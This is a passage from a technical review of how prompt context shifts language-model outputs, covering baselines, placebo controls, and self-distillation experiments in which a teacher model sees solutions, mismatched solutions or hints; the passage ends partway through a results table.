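*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) shows how this can spoil an experiment. Some researchers use language models as simulated customers. They change only the price in the prompt and treat the change in purchases as the effect of price. In an experiment with people, random assignment keeps the customers and the shop the same on average. A simulated customer and shop exist only in the prompt, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. In ordinary text, a high price is a clue to other facts, such as high prices for rival products, so changing the price in the prompt can also change the details the model fills in.

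One study tested GPT-4o-mini on 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When asked for facts the scenario had left out, the model gave higher past prices, higher rival prices and later expiry dates as the current price rose. In a separate simulation of purchases, demand first rose with price and then fell, whereas in a matching survey of about 1,000 people it fell steadily. The model's answers about the missing facts are only indirect evidence about the simulated purchases, because a model that infers a rival's price when asked may not use that price when deciding whether to buy.

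Stating the missing facts, the obvious remedy, also adds new context. When Gui and Toubia gave a fixed price for a rival to Coca-Cola in the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but mentioning it made it decisive for the simulated ones.

A similar trade-off appeared when predicting the choices of real consumers. With 14 demographic facts about each person, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225. Adding a measure of how readily the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but adding further traits raised it back to about 0.20.

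Gui and Toubia's remedy is to state the experimental design in the prompt. If a prompt gives only a price of $5, the model can't tell whether the price happens to be $5 or an experimenter set it there. The two cases have different correct answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Gui and Toubia told the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price. GPT-4o-mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and the other GPT models they tested improved by 1% to more than 60%. Stating the design also helped after fine-tuning on human answers, where the error was 0.113 with the design stated in both training and testing and 0.134 with it stated in neither.

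This test also changed more than one thing at once. The original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert predicting what customers would do, so some of the improvement may come from the change of role. The original prompt also performed very poorly, since answering 50% every time can never give an error above 0.5.

The remedy is harder to apply to the contrast between two copies. A developer could tell both copies that the system prompt was assigned at random and carries no information about the user. But the log-ratio would then measure the prompt's effect on copies that have been told about the random assignment, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

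### The choice of baseline

The measured effect also depends on what replaces the context in the unprompted run. Suppose a model with a system prompt restricting it to medical questions assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Sorry" as its opening word. Here are invented probabilities for the same word under four baselines.

| Baseline context | Probability of "Sorry" | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.05 | 2.08 |
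| Default assistant prompt | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 0.06 | 1.90 |
| Instruction to answer everything | 0.01 | 3.69 |

All four log-ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The default prompt is the right baseline for a developer who wants to know what will change for users who now get that prompt. Irrelevant text as a baseline removes some of the effect of having any text in the prompt. The opposite instruction gives the largest log-ratio because it adds two effects. It lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.01, which contributes 1.61, and the medical prompt contributes the other 2.08.

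Babu and colleagues note that a model's provider may add instructions that researchers can neither see nor control, so a baseline with an empty prompt may still include instructions.

A study of program repair shows how much the baseline can matter. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a small code model had failed a programming problem in all eight earlier attempts, then gave the model four more attempts under each of five prompts.

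| Added to the problem | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The model solved 18 more cases when the prompt included its failed program and the failed tests than when it included only the program. It solved 15 more than with the placebo, but no more than with a fresh attempt. A researcher whose only baseline was the prompt with the failed program would conclude that test results help a lot. That is true if the prompt will include the failed program anyway, but leaving out both the program and the results worked just as well.

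### What the earlier tokens reveal

The unprompted copy's input omits the instruction but includes the response so far, which may reveal the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to answer in French. The opening word "Le" has a probability of 0.95 with the instruction and 0.01 without it, so its log-ratio is 4.554. After "Le", both copies favour French and give the next words almost the same probabilities, so the log-ratios shrink towards zero, even though the whole response would probably have been in English without the instruction.

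Under the Bayes reading from the first section, the log-ratio of a whole response is the amount by which the response raises the log-probability of the context. No probability exceeds 1, so the total can't exceed −log p(c|x). If the instruction had a prior probability of 1%, the limit is 4.605. "Le" alone accounts for 4.554, so all the later words together can add at most 0.051. This limit depends on both runs belonging to one joint distribution.

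The instruction affects the fiftieth token directly, as part of the input, and indirectly, by changing the 49 tokens before it. Comparing the copies on a fixed prefix excludes the indirect effect. To include it, a researcher has to let each copy write its own responses from the beginning and compare the results.

The opposite problem can arise when the student writes the prefix. If the student has already written three sentences in English, the prompted copy receives an instruction to use French followed by an answer that ignores it. It may well continue in English, which would make the log-ratios small even though the response breaks the instruction. A small log-ratio late in a response is therefore weak evidence that the instruction doesn't matter there.

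### Designing a control

Researchers can learn more about the bundle by changing some parts of the context while keeping others.

| Control | Keeps | Changes | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-matched placebo | Length, position, layout | Content | The placebo's own content may have an effect |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Wording | Tone or emphasis may change too |
| Negated instruction | Topic and most words | What the prompt asks for | Mentioning a behaviour may encourage it |
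| Context from another case | Type of text and usual format | Fit with the request | The wrong information may mislead the model |

If a prompt has an effect because of its meaning, a paraphrase should have a similar effect and a placebo should have none. If an instruction and its negation both make a word more probable, at least some of the effect probably comes from the topic they share. The inoculation experiments suggest this happens, since negated versions of the inoculation prompt sometimes brought the unwanted trait back.

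Swapping in context from another case is especially useful when c is a document, a solution or feedback, because the replacement still looks like helpful information. Researchers have swapped the teacher's context this way in self-distillation, and some subtract the effect of a wrong hint to cancel changes in style.

A single placebo can have its own quirks, so it helps to use several. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), a study of persuasive writing, uses a generic prompt and five paraphrases of it, all longer than the average prompt under test. Babu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Luz de Araujo and Roth that compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases, which is better evidence than a comparison with one default prompt.

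Here is how the subtraction works. Suppose that a long context containing an instruction raises the log-probability of a response by 1.2 nats compared with an empty baseline. A placebo of the same length and format raises it by 0.5. The remainder is

1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7,

so the response is about twice as probable with the real context as with the placebo. This much is plain arithmetic, since 0.7 is the log-ratio with the placebo as the baseline.

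We can call the 0.7 the effect of the instruction's content only if we also assume additivity, meaning that the total is the sum of an effect of form and an effect of content, and that form contributes 0.5 whatever the content is. This assumption could easily be false, since a long irrelevant text might distract a model even if a long instruction would not.

Adding a short version of the instruction to an otherwise empty prompt gives a partial check. If the instruction raises the log-probability by 0.9 in this short prompt but by 0.7 in a long one, the effect of its content depends on the prompt. The check works only if the short version has the same meaning as the original.

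KL divergences need more care because they measure the size of a shift but not its direction. If the real context diverges from the baseline by 1.2 and the placebo by 0.5, the placebo may have changed the probabilities of entirely different tokens. Subtracting 0.5 would then remove something that was never part of the 1.2. It is better to compare the real context with the placebo directly.

Even a direct comparison does not remove the effect of the situation each text implies. An encyclopedia passage, for example, can be as long as a system prompt but suggest a different kind of conversation.

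### Placebo tests in prompting research

In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered social survey questions as an invented American, and the researchers changed one detail of the persona at a time. They measured the shift in the distribution of answers by earth mover's distance, which reflects how much probability moves and how far along the answer scale. The average shift was 0.094 when they changed the person's education, 0.016 when they changed "Respondent A" to "Respondent B", and 0.012 when they changed the first letter of the person's name. Each average covers 14,826 pairs of prompts.

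The model was therefore not simply reacting to any edit. But education is also a clue to income, occupation and politics, and the placebos don't control for those inferences because a respondent's letter implies almost nothing about a person.

The results for longer personas hint at the size of this problem. The effect of education fell 29%, from 0.119 when the persona had one attribute to 0.084 when it had four. One possible explanation is that education had been standing in for attributes that the longer persona stated outright. But the two placebo effects also fell, by 21% and 17%, so much of the drop may be because each detail matters less in a longer prompt. Luo and colleagues also caution that these edits measure the effect of changing the model's input, not the effect of education on real people.

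Babu and colleagues found a smaller gap between the effects of real and placebo text. When a model answered their questions twice under the same generic prompt, the two sets of answers matched at 0.979. When it first read its own written description of its preferences, the match with its original answers fell to 0.918. Unrelated prose of similar length, including a text about ocean currents, shifted the answers only modestly less. Without this comparison, the drop would look like a clear effect of the description's content.

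The other conditions show that content can matter a lot. In one group of models, giving a second model a list of the first model's actual answers raised the match between them from 0.863 to 0.960. Self-descriptions also changed the second model's answers, but mostly not toward the first model's, so the size of a shift was a poor guide to whether the text had conveyed the first model's preferences.

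A placebo prompt can also show which changes inside the network are specific to the real prompt. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder not to see false correlations with a reminder of similar length to answer clearly. Both affected internal features associated with structure and instructions, but only the reminder about false correlations substantially raised features associated with analysis and causal reasoning.

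Some apparent benefits are too small to distinguish from a placebo. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), model judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. None of the differences was statistically significant.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tests a long system prompt that tells code models to work like scientists, treating each program as a conjecture and trying to refute it. A model with 0.5 billion parameters got eight attempts at each of 164 problems. It solved 34.8% of them without the prompt and 56.7% with it. It also solved 56.7% with a version of the prompt that kept the section headings but removed the procedures, and 54.3% with a placebo prompt matched for length.

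The detailed procedures therefore brought no visible benefit. This does not show that the prompt's effect came entirely from its form, because the placebo consisted of general advice on good programming, which could itself help. The version with only headings also kept the instructions on how to present the answer, which may have made the programs easier to extract and test. The comparison was not very precise either, since the 95% confidence interval for the full prompt's advantage over the placebo ran from −4.3 to +9.2 points.

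The placebo in İşcan's repair study was more closely matched. It kept the failed program, the request for a correction, the layout and the number of bullet points, and replaced only the test results with generic requirements. The average prompt lengths were 1,483 and 1,476 characters. The model solved 22 cases only with the real results and 7 only with the placebo. This is fairly good evidence that the content helped, although the two versions still differed in vocabulary and in how many numbers they contained. In a separate sample of 60 cases, however, the model did better with the placebo.

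In a follow-up, *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) used feedback based on patterns in earlier errors. On 40 difficult cases, the model solved 10 with the real feedback and 12 with a placebo that left out the error content. İşcan also trained small adapters on the same kind of information. The model solved 8 cases with the real adapter, 8 with no adapter, and 10 with an adapter trained on errors that had been shuffled between problems. All these counts use only the public tests, so some of the programs may still have been wrong.

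İşcan proposes crediting a context's content only if the context beats both the baseline and its placebo. The feedback failed this test, but that doesn't prove its content was useless, because with only 40 cases, 10 solutions against 12 is compatible with a real difference in either direction.

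## Tests that swap or remove the teacher's context

Researchers can also run placebo tests on training. In 2026, several groups tested on-policy self-distillation in maths by giving the teacher the solution to a different problem, or no solution at all, and much of the gain often remained. If the usual explanation is right, and the gain comes from the teacher having read the solution to the problem the student is attempting, most of it should disappear in these tests.

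### A solution to another problem

In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues kept Zhao and colleagues' training loop and changed only the teacher's context. While the student attempts problem A, the teacher's context contains a different problem, B, with its worked solution. The prompt states that B is neither a solution nor a hint for A. They call this on-policy self-distillation from other problems (OP²SD).

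On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with the right solutions and 55.8% after training with other problems' solutions. The table averages scores across three competitions.

| Model | Before training | Right solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

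The smallest model has the highest starting score because it was the only one tested in Qwen3's thinking mode. Each score after training comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the first two rows mean little.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) independently supports the 8B result. It trained the same model on other data and tested it on four maths benchmarks. The model's average score rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the right solutions in the teacher's context, and to 67.6% with mismatched ones.

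Ichihara and colleagues also checked whether the advantage of using other problems' solutions came from blank padding that the code inserted between the prompt and the response. The advantage remained when they moved the padding to the front. Qwen3-4B then averaged 30.8% with other problems' solutions and 20.0% with the right ones.

### Which contexts worked

The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B when the teacher saw other things. Neither copy used thinking mode.

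| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | Average of three competitions |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model, for comparison) | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| The final answer | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| The right solution | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% | 28.5% |
| That algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% | 29.6% |
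| That algebra solution at greater length | 33.9% | 26.0% |
| A worked answer to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 15.9% |

The solution didn't have to be relevant, varied or even correct. The faulty version makes a false claim about divisibility and arrives at 81 instead of 79, yet students trained with it did as well as those trained with the correct version. In a separate test on algebra problems, geometry solutions worked about as well as algebra solutions.

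The physics solutions seem to have damaged the students' ability to finish an answer more than their mathematical ability. On AIME 2024, only 46% of the physics group's responses contained a properly formatted answer, compared with 90% for students trained with other maths problems. Of those answers, about 41% were correct in the physics group and 35% in the maths group. The physics group may have finished mainly the easier problems, but its low overall score is poor evidence that physics examples teach bad mathematics. Students trained with the 1 + 1 example had a similar problem, averaging 19,000 tokens per response, compared with 7,000 for the maths group.

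The collapse to 1.2% without extra context shows that the context mattered in this set-up, but it is puzzling, because training with two identical copies should leave the student roughly unchanged.

The loss function may be responsible. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, explain that the loss in Zhao and colleagues' code caps each token's contribution to the forward KL, p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Their cap is 0.05, but Ichihara and colleagues used 0.000001 for Qwen3-4B.

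Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student drifts to 0.51 and 0.49. The tokens contribute −0.0099 and +0.0101 to the loss, which add up to a small penalty for drifting. If the cap reduces the second contribution to 0.000001, the total is about −0.0099. Drifting now lowers the loss, and drifting further lowers it more.

This calculation assumes that the cap works the same way in both sets of experiments, and Ichihara and colleagues did not test whether the cap caused the collapse. If it did, their results with a non-thinking teacher partly reflect how each context interacts with an unusual loss. The same concern applies to Shrestha and Tessier's results with mismatched solutions, because Shrestha and Tessier used an even lower cap with non-thinking teachers.

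### A thinking teacher and a non-thinking student

Since Zhao and colleagues turned thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, their gains could have come from the solution, the mode or both. Shrestha and Tessier separate the two by adding a third distribution:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

T is the teacher's distribution with the solution, N is the teacher's distribution without it, and S is the student's distribution. The first bracket is the effect of the solution. At the start of training, the second bracket is the effect of the teacher's mode, and it is zero if both copies use the same mode and prompt. Removing the solution leaves only the second bracket.

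In Ichihara and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B improved even when the teacher did not see the solution. Its average score rose from 36.9% to 41.0% when a teacher in thinking mode saw only the problem, and to 40.5% when the teacher also saw the correct solution. When both teacher and student used thinking mode and the teacher had the solution, the score on AIME 2024 was 49.2%, no better than the 49.9% before training. Shrestha and Tessier's 8B students averaged 59.4% when a teacher in thinking mode had the solution and 60.3% when it did not.

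Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran the most thorough test of this explanation. They set the thinking mode separately for the teacher, the student during training, and the final test, with three training runs per condition. When all three settings matched, self-distillation with solutions gave no lasting gain. For the 4B and 8B models, the largest lasting gains came from pairing a thinking teacher with a student trained and tested without thinking.

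In that arrangement, students whose teachers saw only the problem did better than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 1.4 points at 1.7B, 15.2 at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. The 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern "reasoning arbitrage" because the student gains from a mode the same model already has.

In Ichihara and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 67% on AIME 2025 with thinking and 21% without. A student trained without thinking can therefore improve a great deal without learning any new mathematics. With thinking turned on, these students scored about 64%, slightly below the untrained model's 67%.

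The teacher still uses the solution. Qiu and Agarwal had the teacher write its own answers to problems that the untrained model had failed 12 times in a row. The 4B teacher solved 1% with only the problem, 2% with another problem's solution and 64% with the right one. The right solution also helped it recover when it continued a student's attempt that already contained an error.

But teachers given the solution recognised only 13% to 26% of partial attempts containing a mistake as wrong. A teacher can reach the right answer by following the solution, without working out where the student went wrong. In self-distillation the teacher only scores the student's attempt, so its ability to solve the problem may not produce useful feedback.

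### Six versions of the same solution

Zhang and colleagues tested how much showing the teacher a solution adds to training that already works without one. They built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 maths problems, each with six versions of its solution that end with the same answer but give different amounts of reasoning. A teacher with thinking on scored short responses that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote with thinking off. The trained student then took the tests with thinking on. The gains below are in percentage points over the untrained model.

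| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Gain on 384 test problems | Gain on three competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0 | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.15 | 4.35 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 | 3.61 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 | 3.61 |
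| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Training without a solution produced most of the improvement, and longer solutions did not consistently add more. On the test problems, training with the polished solution gained 1.30 points more than training without a solution (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 2.41). That interval does not account for Zhang and colleagues having compared six versions. If none of the six made a difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26%. The polished solution's advantage was no longer significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

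The evidence was stronger in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. After 50 training steps, students whose teachers saw the full trace scored 2.0 points higher than those trained without a solution. By step 100, both groups scored below the untrained model, though the full-trace group still scored higher than the other.

The advantage at step 50 also depended on whether thinking was turned on during the test. With thinking off, the full-trace students scored 10.6 points lower than the students trained without a solution. The students trained without a solution wrote 5,760 tokens per response, compared with 1,809 for the full-trace students and 833 for the untrained model. They had apparently learned to reason at length even with thinking off, and the full trace had reduced this effect.

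In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the right solution with one of similar length from another problem lowered Qwen's accuracy by about two points, for both the polished solution and the key steps. This seems to conflict with Ichihara and colleagues' finding, but they told the teacher that the example came from another problem, and their biggest advantages came from non-thinking teachers. Zhang and colleagues' students whose teachers saw swapped polished solutions still gained 1.6 points over the untrained model, about the same as students whose teachers saw no solution. The swap removed the gain from the right solution but not the gain from the thinking teacher. Each swap used only one training run.

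### Longer attempts reverse the result

All of these gains came when the students wrote short responses without thinking during training. When they wrote long responses in thinking mode, training lowered their accuracy. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the test problems after 50 steps. Before training, it scored 80.2%.

| What the teacher saw | Trained on short, non-thinking responses | Trained on long, thinking responses |
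|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83.6% | 75.2% |
| Polished solution | 84.6% | 77.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 82.4% | 75.1% |

SmolLM3 showed the same reversal with the full trace, scoring 84.8% after short responses and 78.0% after long ones, against 82.2% before training.

The comparison changes three things at once, because the long responses differ in mode and length, and the loss covered only their first 1,024 tokens. Extending the loss to 4,096 tokens, or spreading it across the response, gave no clear improvement at the same training step. The experiment also didn't test long responses without a solution, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the solutions.

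*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, reports that privileged context lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% (relative) and attributes the harm to the kind of information provided. But Zhang and colleagues found that the same information accompanied a gain with short responses and a loss with long ones, so the kind of information can't be the whole explanation.

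### How much the teacher should see

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution with much shorter hints. A strategy hint names a method, a framing hint describes the problem without choosing a method, and a category hint gives only the mathematical area and the type of object. The table shows average scores on three competitions.

| What the teacher saw | Average length in tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
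|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The trained scores use the best checkpoint for each competition, which exaggerates the gain over the untrained model. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated three of the conditions with three training runs each and averaged the scores across all checkpoints. In these averages, the framing and category hints scored higher than the full solution by about 1 point at 4B and about half a point at 8B, while the full solution scored slightly higher at 1.7B.

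An 18-token category hint did about as well as a complete solution, which is surprising because the hint contains almost no information about how to solve a problem. But the teacher was in thinking mode and the student wasn't, and the main comparison has no student trained without a hint. Given the other results, the gain may have come mostly from the difference in mode, with all five contexts adding only a little.

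The full solution also moved the teacher's predictions furthest from the student's at the start of training, at every model size. But it didn't produce the best students at 4B or 8B, so the size of this initial difference is a poor guide to how useful a context will be.

### Content and source

Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used Qwen2.5-7B, a model without a separate thinking mode. They varied both what the context contained and where it came from:

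- The content was a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrased version of the question.
- The source was a larger model, the model itself with a program checking for correct answers, or the model itself without such a check.

They trained one student for each of the nine combinations on each of three datasets, which covered logic puzzles, questions requiring several facts, and maths. They then measured how far each student had moved from the original model, using the average reverse KL per token.

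Content made more difference than source. Among contexts from the same source, the content that moved the student most typically produced 7.2 times the KL of the content that moved it least. Among contexts with the same content, the typical ratio between sources was only 1.4. The weight changes showed a similar pattern. Their average cosine similarity (1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 for students that shared content and 0.26 for students that shared a source.

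Some of this difference may come from response length. Average responses ranged from 5 to 622 tokens, and the student with the highest KL per token averaged only five, about the length of "Final answer: False". Using total KL per response reduced the typical ratios to 2.8 for content and 1.25 for source. The three kinds of content also differ in form and length, and there was no placebo, so the experiment compares types of context and does not isolate the effect of the information in them.

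Students that moved further did not necessarily learn more. On the logic puzzles, the three students whose teachers saw worked solutions moved by similar amounts, but their accuracies differed by as much as 42 points depending on where the solutions came from. On the maths problems, eight of the nine students showed no clear change in accuracy, and the ninth lost 7.7 points. Davion and Rui did only one training run per condition, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

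### When the right content is necessary

The teacher needed the right solution when it had to solve hard problems itself, and having that solution may account for a point or two of the students' gains in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Students with a thinking teacher made most of their improvement without it. With a non-thinking teacher, a suitable maths example was enough, though the capped loss makes those results hard to interpret.

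A likely reason is that the models could already solve many of these problems. Ichihara and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B before and after training on 22 problems that the untrained model had failed in all 48 attempts. Training added only three correct responses across all 22 problems, whether it used the right solutions, other problems' solutions, or none. Nearly all the improvement came on problems the model sometimes solved before training.

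However, an unrelated article can't supply facts that are new to the model. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters from 2025, the information had to come from the teacher's context.

A maths solution fits only one problem, and the student never sees it during the test. A behavioural instruction such as "be cautious with money" applies to every request, so the student can learn its effect as a general habit. The maths results are therefore good evidence that a higher score doesn't prove the context's content was learned, but weak evidence that instructions fail to transfer. They also come from short training runs on models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen3 family.

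Dhoot and colleagues' constitution about a mineral collection is the closest behavioural equivalent of a swapped solution. In the two Gemma models, it raised the students' caution much less than the risk-averse constitutions did, so replacing the content removed most of the effect.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, compared giving the teacher instructions with giving it answers. Their student, usually Qwen3-1.7B, translated English statements into formal logic, and a solver checked the conclusion. The teacher saw either the correct translation or a general formatting rule, such as always writing out the symbol for "every". The rule that worked best on the training dataset also beat the correct translations on other datasets in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 points. The teacher was a larger model from the same family, but a student trained by that teacher without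 extra context serves as a baseline for the larger model's contribution.

Yu and colleagues tested five rules, so for each rule, the other four can serve as rough placebos. On the ProofWriter dataset, the student often left out the symbol for "every". With a 4B teacher, the rule about that symbol raised the score by 17.1 points over training without extra context, while the other rules raised it by 0.5 to 5.7. The rate of this error fell by 21.9 percentage points with that rule and by 12.4 without a rule, so the rule's content probably mattered.

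On another dataset, ProverQA, the best rule for the teacher was to use one name for each concept. It raised the score by 13.0 points, but inconsistent names were rare to begin with and became slightly more common after training. The rule evidently helped in some way other than by making names more consistent.

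## Style, length and credit for single tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, or advantage, based on a verifier's check of the final answer, even though some tokens affect that answer more than others. In a maths solution, for example, a well-chosen substitution can determine whether the answer is correct, while a comma rarely does.

The log-ratio gives each token its own score, so it seems to offer a way to do better with little extra compute. If a copy prompted with the correct solution assigns a token a much higher probability than the unprompted copy does, the token may have helped the response succeed, or it may just fit the way a model writes when it already has the solution.

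### Where the log-ratio is large

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, classed numbers, operators, symbols and a short list of mathematical words in maths responses as task tokens. They classed punctuation, line breaks, common function words and words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" as style tokens. With a correct solution as the context, the average absolute log-ratio was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens. They call this "privilege-induced style drift".

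Part of this gap reflects how predictable the tokens are. After "12 × 12 =", both copies give "144" nearly all of the probability, so its log-ratio is close to zero however important the number is. At the start of a sentence, many words are possible, so the context can change their probabilities more. Some of the style tokens also affect the answer, since making "Wait" less likely can prevent a correction. The two averages show where the context changes the model's predictions, not which tokens matter.

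A few extreme tokens can also dominate the total. *Residual Advantage* (2026) subtracts the average log-ratio at each position in 256 responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Half of the resulting total comes from the 4% of tokens that the teacher gave a probability below 0.0001.

Responses became shorter during training with all four earlier self-distillation methods that Pan and colleagues tested in their maths experiments. A finished solution contains few false starts, so a copy of the model prompted with one predicts fewer false starts.

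In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) studied this effect by training Qwen3-4B on the teacher's signal alone, with no separate reward for correct answers. The model started with thinking mode off. Moving it towards a teacher with a correct solution shortened its responses and left its average score on six maths benchmarks roughly unchanged.

Moving the student away from a teacher with a wrong solution had the opposite effect. The student began to reason at length, as if thinking mode were on, and its accuracy rose sharply, though not to the level the original model reached with thinking on. Its responses then kept growing until they hit the limit of 28,000 tokens, and accuracy collapsed. Moving the student away from a teacher with a correct solution had the same effect, so the solution's correctness can't explain the change in length.

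### Praise and condemnation

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested the log-ratio by scoring each of 400 responses to 100 maths problems under two prompts. One prompt described the solution as correct and brilliant, and the other described it as wrong and terrible. Between 8% and 10% of tokens changed noticeably in probability under both prompts. For 91.4% to 95.8% of these tokens, depending on the model, the probability either rose under both prompts or fell under both.

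The tokens that moved most often included "The", "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore". Most digits and operators barely moved.

Praise and condemnation are a weak test of whether the log-ratio can identify good steps, because neither prompt contains information about which steps are good. He and colleagues therefore tried three more pairs of prompts on Qwen3-1.7B. The next table counts every token in the vocabulary whose probability changed noticeably under the positive prompt, not just the tokens in the response. The last column gives the share of the two prompts' combined changes that fell on the same tokens in the same direction.

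| Pair of prompts | Same direction | Opposite direction | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or condemnation | 77–79% | 13–15% | 58% |
| Right answer, marked correct or incorrect | 72–76% | 11–14% | 64% |
| Plain statement that the response is right or wrong | 89–92% | 5–6% | 79% |
| Correct or incorrect worked solution | 64–65% | 19–21% | 53% |

The worked solutions, which give the model the most information, produced the most reversals. Even a perfect measure of correctness would show some agreement, because right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share notation and many valid steps.

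He and colleagues also modified GRPO so that, for the tokens with the largest log-ratios, the sign of the log-ratio determined whether training made the token more or less likely. This reversed the verifier's direction for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the average reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the model was repeating words such as "the" and "but".

They conclude that these directions are unreliable. But if a right and a wrong context change style similarly, subtracting one log-ratio from the other should remove much of the effect of style and leave a signal that depends more on correctness.

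### Subtracting a wrong solution

RLCSD, Pan and colleagues' method, does this subtraction inside GRPO:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and a verifier sorts them into right and wrong. The program skips problems where all eight have the same result.
2. The program scores each response with a correct solution in the context, then with each of four wrong solutions taken from the model's other failed attempts. The template is identical, so even a wrong solution appears as the reference solution, with its final answer labelled correct.
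3. The program computes the contrast for each token:

 e = log p(yₜ | correct solution, …) − log [average of p(yₜ | wrong solution, …)].

4. It uses e to adjust the token's advantage, without letting the adjustment change the advantage's sign.

The contrast is a log-ratio whose baseline is the model prompted with wrong solutions, and the unprompted copy's probability cancels out. If a worked solution, right or wrong, makes the token "Therefore" three times as likely as it is in the unprompted copy, that token's contrast is zero.

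Averaging over several wrong solutions helps because there are many ways to be wrong. If a response contains a sign error but the wrong solution in the context misreads the question, that solution doesn't specifically support the sign error, so the contrast may not penalise it. To measure the problem, Pan and colleagues had a language model pick the least similar wrong solution for each failed response. The average contrast then had the wrong sign for 51% of the failed responses. With four wrong solutions drawn at random, the rate was under 8%. Since the 51% comes from deliberately mismatched solutions, the drop overstates the advantage of four random solutions over one random solution.

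For the last step, suppose half of the eight responses are right. GRPO then gives every token an advantage of +1 in the right responses and −1 in the wrong ones. RLCSD adds 0.5 × tanh(e/1.3), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and ignores very small adjustments. A token with e = 1.3 gets an adjustment of 0.38, so its advantage becomes 1.38 in a right response and −0.62 in a wrong one. If an adjustment would push an advantage past zero, the program sets the advantage to zero, so the verifier determines the direction of every update and the contrast changes only its size.

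The subtraction narrowed the gap between style and task tokens, but the contexts weren't fully matched. In the main experiments, the correct solutions came from the dataset and the wrong ones from the model itself, so the contrast can still include differences in writing style between the two.

### How much the contrast helped

The table shows average accuracy on three maths competitions and on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The fourth column gives the best result from four methods that use only a correct solution.

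| Model and task | Before | GRPO | Best with correct solution only | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 51.9% | 55.1% | 52.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 75.5% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 76.6% | 78.6% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B, maths | 77.3% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
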